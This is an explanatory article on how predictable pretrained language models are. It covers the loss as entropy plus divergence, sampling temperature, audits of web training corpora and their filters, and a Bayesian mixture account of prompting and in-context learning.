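# How predictable a pretrained language model's behaviour is when it has learned from the whole range of web text

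## What a pretrained model learns, and what one might predict about it

A language model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. In a stage called pretraining, developers adjust the network's numerical parameters until it predicts a very large body of text, the corpus, well. Much of the corpus usually comes from the web, including encyclopedia articles, forum arguments, extremist posts, spam and program code. The finished model can continue almost any text a user types, and the continuation may resemble any of these. How well one can predict the type, accuracy and offensiveness of a continuation depends first on what the model learns in pretraining.

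### Next-token prediction

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings, often a word or part of one, from a vocabulary that the developer fixes before training. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn, so a model that predicts only one token at a time still defines a distribution over texts of any length. The corpus contains the actual next token at every position, so nobody has to label the data, which is why the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) use the word "self-supervised".

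The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns each token a probability given the words before it, so "chocolate" gets a probability given "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural), and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9 nats. Many authors report the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

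Low loss also means good compression, because the best code for a token of probability p uses −log₂ p bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus.

### Why the loss has a floor

Write P for the distribution the text comes from and Q for the model's distribution. The expected loss on a text x from P is the average of log 1/Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by P(x) inside the logarithm splits it in two, which is all there is to the proof in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024):

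E[log 1/Q(x)] = E[log 1/P(x)] + E[log P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows P perfectly, so training cannot reduce it. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from text to model, is the extra loss from using Q in place of P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The loss is therefore lowest when Q equals P. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) gives the same identity per word, dividing by the number of words. Proposition 2.1 of *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the result for single contexts. The optimal prediction after any context is the text's own conditional distribution, which gives the probability that each possible continuation follows that context.

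Suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" 75% of the time and by "Sydney", which is wrong, the other 25%. The entropy of that next word is 0.56 nats. The model with the lowest possible loss gives the two cities those same probabilities, and its loss equals the entropy. A model that gave Canberra 95% would be correct more often, but its loss would be 0.79 nats, made up of 0.56 of entropy and 0.23 of divergence. Training would therefore push it back towards the error. The same applies to slurs, spam and broken code. If a certain share of the corpus's continuations of a prompt are bad, the model with the lowest loss produces bad continuations of that prompt at the same rate.

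It would also stay uncertain. Perfect training removes the divergence and leaves the 0.56 nats where they were.

Real models fall short of this ideal because optimisation is imperfect, data are finite and a network can represent only so much. The expected loss weights every context by how often it occurs, so a model can be badly wrong about a rare prompt while its average loss barely changes. Predictions about rare prompts are therefore less secure, even when the divergence over the whole corpus is small.

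Researchers treat the training corpus as a sample from some larger distribution, P, and measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on. P cannot be the corpus itself, because most long passages occur there only once, and a model that fitted them perfectly would recite them. Nobody knows the entropy of P. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, call it the fundamental limit on improvement and add that it is difficult to estimate in advance. Researchers also cannot separate the two terms of the loss on a single word. A high loss there may reflect the model's ignorance or a word that no reader could have foreseen, and according to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), only asking humans would settle which.

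### Prompts, sampling and temperature

To get text from a model, a user supplies a prompt, which is the text to continue. The software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Most software lets the user change the odds with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 75% and 25% in the Australian example become 90% and 10%, and near 0 the software picks Canberra every time. Lowering the temperature helps here only because most of the invented corpus is right. If Sydney had been the answer in three quarters of it, the software would pick Sydney every time at a temperature near 0. Even with a perfect model, low-temperature output is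 not a representative sample of the corpus, because it suppresses whatever is less common there.

### Base models and assistants

The decomposition describes a base model, the model that exists at the end of pretraining. Most familiar chatbots have also gone through post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as refining the base model for a specific application. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, set out the usual steps. Developers first train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, with special markers to show where each begins, and count the loss only on the response. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one rejected, to widen the gap between the probabilities it gives them. Some also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check, such as correct answers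 to mathematics problems. After these steps, the model's target is no longer the corpus. Answering "Sydney" a quarter of the time would therefore be a failure in an assistant, even though it might be exactly what a base model is trained to do.

Chan and colleagues argue that a base model is trained to produce plausible text, and that any correctness is incidental. Better source material does not remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. Given a multiple-choice question, a base model may continue with a wrong option and then an explanation of why it is wrong, as some textbooks do. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a published pretraining corpus, including a worked example of a common mistake about supply and demand.

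This is an accurate account of the training objective, but it is less informative about results. Where questions in the corpus are mostly followed by correct answers, a good imitator mostly answers correctly, for the same statistical reason that it sometimes reproduces the textbook's deliberate error. The accuracy of a base model's answers therefore depends on the corpus and the prompt, and it can be measured.

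### Four things one might predict

People who ask whether a language model is predictable may mean different things. The table gives the answer to each version of the question for a perfect model of the invented corpus at temperature 1.

| What one wants to predict | After "The capital of Australia is" |
|---|---|
| Average loss on text like the corpus | 0.56 nats for this word |
| Distribution of continuations | Canberra 75%, Sydney 25% |
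| Expected quality, here accuracy | 75% |
| One particular continuation | Canberra is the best guess, and wrong one time in four |

Although the distribution in this example is known exactly, nobody can say which city the next draw will produce without knowing the random numbers that the sampler will use. Exact prediction quickly becomes harder as the text gets longer. If a model's uncertainty averages 1 nat per token, a typical continuation of 100 tokens has a probability of around e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so an observer could understand the model completely and still never guess its next paragraph.

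Average loss is the easiest of these to predict because it combines so many tokens that chance variation in single words cancels out. Ganguli and colleagues contrast its regularity with the unpredictability of particular outputs. However, a model's loss also depends on the tokenizer and the dataset, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, which makes it awkward to compare models from different companies. One remedy is to divide the loss by bytes of text instead of tokens, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) do in *Olmo 3* when they compare small models during development. The choice of text matters as much. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on a held-out sample of the company's own code. These figures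 don't directly measure how well the models predict a forum thread.

Average loss is also not enough to predict how good the output will be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and stresses that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. But in the experiments reported in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), loss per byte did not reliably predict how well models would perform after post-training. In the Australian example, the more accurate model has the higher loss.

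Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it on a prompt and read off the probability of every possible next token. They can also calculate the probability of a particular longer continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, but they cannot list every continuation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. Forecasting these probabilities without running the model is a different task. Someone who has only the prompt and some idea of what the corpus contains must work out what usually follows text of that kind, and rely on the model having learned it.

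Expected quality is an average over the distribution, and researchers estimate it by sampling. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses from Olmo-3-7B, a base model with public training data, to each problem in a set of mathematics questions. A single response was correct 42% of the time. When the researchers fixed the first two tokens of the response, a piece of punctuation with line breaks followed by "Okay", the figure rose to 78% with the same model parameters. Such an average can be stable enough to measure and still apply only to one exact wording, so a quality score for a model means little without the prompts used to obtain it.

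### What "the web" leaves out

Base models imitate P rather than the web itself, and developers decide what P is. In the Australian example, if a developer's filter removes half of the pages that name Sydney, the perfect model's error rate drops from 25% to about 14%, even though the web hasn't changed. In general, P is a weighted mixture of the distributions of many sources, such as encyclopedias, forums and code repositories, and the developer sets the weights.

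Olmo 3 shows how many choices developers make about a base model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues made a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, repeating some of the documents they rated higher in quality. The mix contains web pages, code and academic papers converted from PDF files. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens in midtraining, a later and more selective stage of pretraining. This data includes question-and-answer text, instructions with responses, and "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem step by step. They say they did this to prepare the model for post-training. The model they call the base model has already been trained on all of this data.

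The word "Okay", which Wang and colleagues used as an opening in their experiment, was not an arbitrary choice, since it begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data. Someone who thought that base model simply reflected the human web would have had little reason to expect the word to have such an effect.

Other developers go further, and according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, several leading coding models are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of data suited to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into instructions with answers, about three pairs per document, and pretrains on those instead. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) learn from synthetic text alone, with instruction following written into the corpus. For comparison, the researchers trained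 two otherwise identical models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question without post-training, but the synthetic model could. All three were base models by the usual definition when pretraining ended, yet they responded quite differently to questions.

Machine-written text may also enter the training data unplanned, since web pages now contain a good deal of it. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the researchers could not rule out that recent base models such as Llama had trained on other models' output, and they considered davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, relatively clean. Experiments on models of that generation come closer to testing how a network imitates human writing. A surprising continuation from a newer model may come from another model's text, and an outsider cannot be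 sure without the training data.

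## What web training text contains

The corpora that outsiders can inspect come mostly from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2007 and lets anyone download its archive. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, captured between 2 and 18 June. Few of these pages come from famous sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks domains by how many well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, the lowest 99% of domains, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, held 70.5% of the pages with enough text to study. The top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, held 2.7%.

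Several projects have filtered these archives into training corpora. C4 (2019) contained hundreds of gigabytes of text, while FineWeb and DCLM (both 2024) reached trillions of tokens (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*). Later projects reused cleaning rules from RefinedWeb (2023). Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens made for the Olmo models, combines web pages with Reddit threads, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books.

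### From web page to training text

Most of what a crawler downloads is code for displaying the page. In the June 2026 crawl, the compressed raw files take up 82.68 tebibytes, and the plain text extracted from them takes up 5.69 tebibytes. Extraction software is then used to keep the main text of each page and drop the menus, cookie notices and footers. Visokay and colleagues could recover at least 500 characters of main text from only 58% of the pages captured between 2019 and 2026.

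The next step is to identify the language. By Common Crawl's labels, about 36% of the usable pages in August 2026 were in English only, 37% had no English, and 25% combined English with another language. Dolma is almost entirely English, so this step excludes a large part of the web. Technical limits also affect what a corpus contains. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) describe assembling more than two trillion tokens at the chip maker NVIDIA, including web text in 52 languages. They had to take their Chinese and Japanese text from an older corpus because their extraction software could not handle writing without spaces between words.

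Deduplication removes repeated text. Parmar and colleagues computed a 128-bit fingerprint for each document, kept one document for each fingerprint, and then looked for near-copies. This changes the mixture of training text, because a press release posted on 500 sites would otherwise count 500 times.

Simple rules then discard pages that don't look like prose. Parmar and colleagues drop documents with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, those whose average word length is under three characters or over ten, and those in which over 30% of the lines are duplicates or over 15% of the characters are digits. They also score English documents with a small statistical model trained on high-quality text, and drop any with a perplexity above 5,000. Because all these rules concern form, they keep a fluent essay about a conspiracy but may drop an accurate table of melting points.

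Filtering and deduplication remove most of the text in a web crawl. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied RefinedWeb's filtering rules and deduplication to 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, which left 200 billion, about 12%.

### Topics, formats and stories

Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics and 24 formats to classify those 200 billion tokens. They had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels and ran them on the whole corpus. Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of the text. Product pages made up 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections, which include discussion forums, 8.3%. Knowledge articles, the format that includes Wikipedia, made up 3.6%, and spam and advertisements made up 2.2% even after cleaning. The text was spread more evenly across topics, the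 largest of which was entertainment at 8.1%.

An earlier survey found a similar mix. Parmar and colleagues classified over 90 Common Crawl snapshots from the years up to August 2023, and found that news articles, blogs and the websites of organisations, products and individuals made up more than 65% of documents, while conversation was scarce. The two surveys use different categories, and the earlier one counts documents while the other counts tokens, but both suggest that ordinary blogs and business pages make up a far larger share of web text than reference works do.

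A text's source is only a rough guide to how it is written. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma on 12 features of storytelling. Reddit and Gutenberg scored high on conflict and on telling events from a character's point of view, and lower on fixing events in time. Wikipedia had the opposite profile. Yet the average spread of scores within a source was 0.96 times the spread in the whole sample. The ratio was 0.68 for Wikipedia and 1.09 for Reddit, which means Reddit was more varied than the sample as a whole. The sample deliberately over-represents stories, so it can't show how common they are in Dolma. It does show that Reddit text isn't all written in one way, which matters when predicting a continuation from the source that a prompt resembles.

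### What quality classifiers select

Many developers then filter the cleaned text with a quality classifier. They train a small, fast model on examples of text they want, or on a sample of scored pages, to predict from the text alone whether a page resembles the examples or what score it would get. They run the model over the corpus and keep the highest-scoring pages until they have enough tokens.

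The definition of quality depends on the classifier's training examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, Llama 3 70B rated the educational value of web pages from 0 to 5, and a model with 110 million parameters learned to reproduce its ratings. DCLM's classifier uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, and gives high scores to pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Parmar and colleagues had human annotators label pages "high" if the text was grammatical, coherent, useful and free of boilerplate, and automatically "low" if it contained anything pornographic, profane or toxic. None of these definitions requires checking whether a page is true.

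A quality filter also changes the mix of text types. If a type makes up a share w of the corpus, and the filter keeps a fraction a of that type and a fraction A of all text, the type's share becomes w × a/A. Wettig and colleagues measured the shares before and after each filter.

| Share of text (%) | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
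| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Both filters kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, an acceptance rate of roughly 15%. That rate implies that FineWeb-Edu's classifier accepted over half of the academic writing and about 3% of the spam. The two filters also differ in their effects on many other kinds of text. For example, DCLM's increases the share of comment sections by half, while FineWeb-Edu's nearly halves it. Someone who knows only that a developer "filtered for quality" can't tell whether the filtering raised or lowered the share of comment sections in the training data.

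Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from this change in the mix. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on nine question-answering tests. Models trained on the cleaned crawl scored 51.6%, and those trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection scored 54.2%. When the researchers kept the filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category, the score was 53.8%, which preserves 84% of the gain. The same procedure preserved only 35% of the gain from DCLM's filter, so more of that filter's benefit must come from differences between pages of the same kind. These percentages are rough because the gains are only a few points in very small models, but the change in the mix seems to account for most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit.

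The filters made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text because they changed the distribution the models learned. On held-out text from the cleaned crawl, perplexity rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's selection, an extra 0.19 nats of loss per token, even though the test scores improved.

No single mix of text suits every purpose. Wettig and colleagues used small training runs to predict the best proportions for two popular tests. The predicted share for science and technology was 26% for MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and 2% for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to an everyday situation.

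### Weighting the sources

Finally, developers decide how often to draw on each source. The English part of Parmar and colleagues' collection has 889 billion tokens of web crawl, 94 billion of news, 59 billion of conversation, mostly from Reddit, and 35 billion of books. Another 212 billion tokens are program code. If they sampled in proportion to size, the crawl would far outweigh the other sources, so they tried other weights. One method, UniMax, spreads the weight as evenly as it can while limiting the number of passes through any source. According to Parmar and colleagues, developers of English corpora had most often set the weights by hand, based on their own judgement of which sources were good.

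This step can restore sources that an earlier step removed. RefinedWeb filters Wikipedia and GitHub out of the crawl so that developers can add them back separately, in whatever amount they choose. A source's share of the web is therefore a poor guide to its share of the training data, and later experiments show how changing that share affects a model.

### Toxic and extremist text

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) measured harmful text before and after filtering by using a prompted language model to classify a sample of 3 million pages. It classified 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, including sexual content (2.2% of pages), illegal activities (0.82%) and ideological harm (0.24%). After filtering, the toxic share was 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, so FineWeb's cleaning removed very little toxic text, at least by this classifier's definition.

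Parmar and colleagues found that pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protest often received high toxicity scores, yet these pages had the third-highest proportion of high-quality text of any subject area. Most were news articles. A filter that removes pages with high toxicity scores can therefore remove careful reporting about violence along with abuse.

Extremist writing is much rarer than toxic text in general. For *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) drew 200,000 random documents from Dolma and had language models pick out those that met published definitions of extremism. A second model rechecked the selection. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the remaining texts and found extremist narratives in ten and hate speech in six. Four others were news reports about extremists or terrorists. From this, the researchers estimated that the sample contained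 about 100 extremist documents, or one in 2,000.

They describe this as a lower bound because they had no good way to check the documents that the models had passed over. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 30 texts read, the true proportion of extremist or hateful documents among those selected could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%. The 0.24% figure for ideological harm in Common Crawl is about five times higher, but it comes from a different corpus and uses a different definition.

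A small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from code, so one in 2,000 would be 2.5 million documents, or more than a billion tokens if they are of average length. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 4.3 billion tokens of the collection that Parmar and colleagues assembled.

Blocking known extremist sites would remove only some of the extremist text. The texts that Mattheis identified all came from different domains, and many were comments on message boards and general information sites. But five documents in the sample came from Kiwi Farms, a notorious discussion board that a simple blocklist would have excluded. None of the 30 texts was jihadist propaganda, perhaps because platforms remove such material to comply with anti-terrorism rules. If so, website moderators affect what a model can imitate before any developer filters a crawl.

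### Text written by machines

Since 2022, the web has also come to contain a lot of text from language models. Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and estimated that 22.9–24.4% of usable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Among English-language pages, the figure was 32.8%. Because software for detecting AI text makes mistakes, they corrected for its error rates. They estimated how often it wrongly flagged human text by using crawls from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text.

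The share was about 6% on .edu and .gov domains, 29.5% on .com, and highest on the sites with the fewest important links. It has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The date of a crawl therefore matters as much as the filter. A corpus made from 2021 snapshots has hardly any AI-written text, while one made from 2026 snapshots may have a lot. These estimates describe the raw crawl and count a page even if AI only edited it, so they don't give the share of AI-written tokens in a finished corpus. Filtering could raise or lower that share. A classifier that scores pages higher for resembling GPT-4 conversations might well favour AI-written pages.

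Developers also use models to rewrite web pages as training data. Niklaus and colleagues describe this as a standard part of training data and cite Nemotron-CC, a corpus for which researchers rephrased two trillion tokens. Their own corpus, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens of web text that a model has rewritten in formats such as tutorials, tables, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers. One of the Nemotron prompts is for a paraphrase in the formal English of Wikipedia. If the original page was wrong, the paraphrase may repeat the error in an encyclopedic style, so in a corpus with many such rewrites, that style is weaker evidence that a text is reliable.

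### What audits leave unmeasured

Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat these audits on the corpora behind the main commercial models, because those corpora remain undisclosed. Parmar and colleagues noted in 2024 that most leading developers did not reveal how they turned raw data into training sets. Nikolaev and Mattheis think most general-purpose models have probably trained on documents found in Dolma, because so much of Dolma comes from Common Crawl and C4. That seems likely, but outsiders still don't know how heavily each company weighted its sources or what filters it may have added.

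Even for open corpora, the audits do not measure what fraction of the statements about capital cities, medicines or tax law are false, though this matters for predicting a model's accuracy. They report how much of the cleaned crawl is academic writing or spam, but Wettig and colleagues point out that their categories do not capture how many factual errors a page contains.

The shares also describe the corpus as a whole rather than the documents relevant to a particular prompt. About one document in 2,000 in Dolma is extremist or hateful, but the proportion is presumably far higher among documents that contain a neo-Nazi slogan, and those are the documents that affect how a model continues the slogan.

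## Theory of the prompt as evidence about the source

A neo-Nazi slogan in the prompt makes an extremist continuation more likely than the small share of such text in the corpus would suggest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of this increase from each source's share of the corpus and how likely each source is to produce the slogan. Researchers have built a theory of prompting on this calculation. The theory's main weakness is that "source" can mean many different things.

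### From corpus shares to posterior weights

Suppose a corpus has several sources, numbered by k, and source k gives each possible text x a probability pₖ(x). If source k makes up a share wₖ of the corpus, the distribution of the whole corpus is the mixture

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)

where the weights add up to one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that one can write a language model's distribution this way, with the sources of its training text as components, and that a prompt changes their weights.

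The change follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let c be a prompt and y a continuation. A model with the lowest possible loss gives y the probability p(cy)/p(c), where cy is the prompt followed by the continuation. Within one source, pₖ(cy) is pₖ(c) times pₖ(y | c). Putting the mixture into both the numerator and the denominator gives

p(y | c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) pₖ(y | c), where wₖ(c) = wₖ pₖ(c) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(c)

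Here wₖ(c) is the posterior probability that the prompt came from source k. The perfect model's prediction is an average of what each source would write next, weighted by these probabilities. Training requires no source labels. The formula describes the output of any model that reaches the minimum loss, whatever happens inside the network.

When one compares two sources, a and b, the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum over the prompt's tokens:

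log [wₐ(c)/w_b(c)] = log (wₐ/w_b) + Σₜ log [pₐ(cₜ | earlier tokens) / p_b(cₜ | earlier tokens)]

The left side is the log odds between the two sources. It starts at a value set by their shares of the corpus, and each token adds a term. A word such as "the" adds almost nothing, while a footnote marker or forum slang might shift the log odds by several nats in either direction.

### A worked example

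Suppose encyclopedic text has a weight of 0.02 in some corpus, and each token of a prompt provides 0.3 nats of evidence for it over everything else. The log odds start at log(0.02/0.98), or −3.9. They reach zero, or even odds, after about 13 tokens, and the posterior weight reaches 95% after about 23. If encyclopedic continuations are accurate 95% of the time and all others 60% of the time, the expected accuracy is 0.60 plus 0.35 times the posterior weight.

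| Prompt tokens | Log odds (nats) | Weight of encyclopedic text | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 10 | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 23 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 8.1 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

Most of the change in accuracy comes between the tenth and twenty-third tokens, although every token carries the same amount of evidence. The first five tokens and the last 17 barely affect accuracy.

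Even large changes in a source's share of the corpus have only as much effect as a few tokens of prompt. Doubling the share of encyclopedic text from 2% to 4% adds 0.7 nats, as much as two to three tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which raised the share of knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, added about 1.6 nats, or five tokens at the same rate. On this account, a developer's choice of sources has most effect on short prompts and on prompts that could have come from any source.

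Real prompts would deviate from the table because the evidence varies from token to token. If the prompt is encyclopedic, the 0.3 nats per token is an average, equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources' predictions. If the standard deviation is 1 nat per token and the tokens vary independently, the total evidence after 23 tokens averages 6.9 nats, with a standard deviation of 4.8. A prompt whose total is one standard deviation below average would give encyclopedic text a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.95 in the table.

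The rate would also tend to fall as the prompt grows, because "everything else" is itself a mixture. The opening words soon rule out spam and product pages, leaving textbooks and news reports, which are harder to tell from an encyclopedia.

Some possible sources of a prompt may be impossible to tell apart by style. Suppose a fifth of the pages that read like an encyclopedia are machine paraphrases of unreliable originals, and these paraphrases are 60% accurate, while the other pages are 95% accurate. If a prompt contains nothing that the paraphrases would word differently, the probability that it came from one stays at a fifth however long the prompt gets, and the model's accuracy levels off at 88% instead of 95%.

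The average loss barely reflects any of this. Because p(x) is at least wₖpₖ(x), the mixture's total loss on a document from source k exceeds that of a specialist in source k by at most log(1/wₖ). For encyclopedic text in the example, this bound is 3.9 nats for the whole document. With N equally common sources and a context of τ tokens, the bound is log(N)/τ per token. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) also gives a bound of this form. For 1,000 sources and 500 tokens, it is 0.014 nats per token. A model could spread its probability over many sources for the first dozen tokens and still have almost the same average loss as one given the source from the start.

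### Prompts made of examples

The best-known application of the formula is to in-context learning, in which a language model performs a task after seeing examples of it in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate it with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model gives "Polish" the highest probability.

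Their explanation starts from an invented corpus. Each document has a hidden concept θ, drawn at random from a prior distribution p(θ). A concept might be the Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Mathematically, it sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each. A language model that fits this corpus exactly continues a prompt according to the posterior predictive distribution:

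p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the mixture formula with an integral instead of a sum, because concepts may vary continuously. If the examples concentrate p(concept | prompt) on one concept, the model in effect continues the prompt as a document of that kind.

Almost no training document looks like the prompt. A biography might follow "German" with "physicist", but it is very unlikely to follow it with "Mahatma Gandhi". Textbook theorems about Bayesian inference generally assume that the data come from one of the distributions under consideration, or at least that the observations are independent, and these prompts meet neither condition.

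The inference can still succeed because posterior weights depend only on ratios. An odd jump lowers the probability of the prompt under every concept, and most of the penalty cancels. Suppose the jump has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the biography concept and 1 in 5,000 under a rival. The jump then moves the log odds against the biography by only 0.7 nats. If each example also contains five tokens that favour the biography by 0.3 nats each, the log odds shift towards the biography by 0.8 nats per example. With only two such tokens per example, they shift towards the rival by 0.1 nats, so adding examples makes the inference less accurate.

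Xie and colleagues turn this into a proof. For each rival concept θ, they take the log of the prompt's probability under θ divided by its probability under the true concept θ*, and divide by the number of examples, n. If the result, rₙ(θ), settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks in proportion to exp(n·rₙ(θ)). The delimiter between examples, such as a line break, lets them treat the examples as nearly independent, with a limited error for each one. They call θ* distinguishable if, for every rival θ,

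Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up how far the two concepts' predictions differ at each token j of an example. The right side bounds the error that the fresh start and the delimiter can introduce. Longer examples increase only the left side. The theorem states that if θ* is distinguishable, then as n goes to infinity the model's most likely output becomes the most likely output under θ*, and no predictor could have a lower error rate.

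That result concerns the most likely output, which software picks at a temperature near 0. The proof allows the other probabilities to be somewhat off, so it doesn't guarantee the right distribution at temperature 1.

Further theorems cover concepts too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition. Confusing one of these with θ* adds limited error because their outputs are similar, and that error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of an example. One of these theorems gives a weaker guarantee when a small change of concept alters the predictions sharply at some positions and hardly at all at others. This would apply to an encyclopedia and its unreliable imitator, since they might agree on every word except the fact in question.

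### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues also tested whether real networks behave this way. They generated a dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, from an equal mixture of five concepts. They used it to train transformers (the usual architecture for language models) and LSTMs (an older kind of network). The prompts contained up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. For both kinds of network, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory implies.

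The comparisons that removed parts of the set-up are more informative. Extra examples in the prompt didn't help when the training data had only one concept, or when the researchers trained the network on random transitions, even though it saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens in that case. Variety in the training data was therefore not enough without the mixture structure.

Other results fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 ten-token examples, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but accuracies of 81% and 85%. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss, 1.35, reached 96%. The theory assumes a perfect fit, so it cannot account for these gaps. Accuracy also varied by 10–40% across different orderings of the same four examples. If examples were fully independent given the concept, order would have no effect on the posterior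 weights, because a sum is the same in any order. Some of the variation might come from the junctions between examples, where order does affect the probabilities, and some from the network's imperfect fit.

In another version of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, though it could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout was distracting at first.

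### From infinitely many examples to a few

A theorem about infinitely many examples implies little about a prompt with five. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) give guarantees for finite numbers of examples. Their results also cover mixtures that need not consist of hidden Markov models, and models that fit the corpus only approximately. They prove that the ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong component to its probability under the right one falls exponentially with the number of examples and with the divergence between the components.

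Their guarantee still holds if someone randomly flips the answers in the examples, because the rest of the text identifies the task. They conclude that in-context learning is more about recognising a task than learning one. However, this robustness to flipped answers depends on which components the corpus contains. If it also contained a source of confidently wrong answers, wrong answers in the prompt would be evidence for that source.

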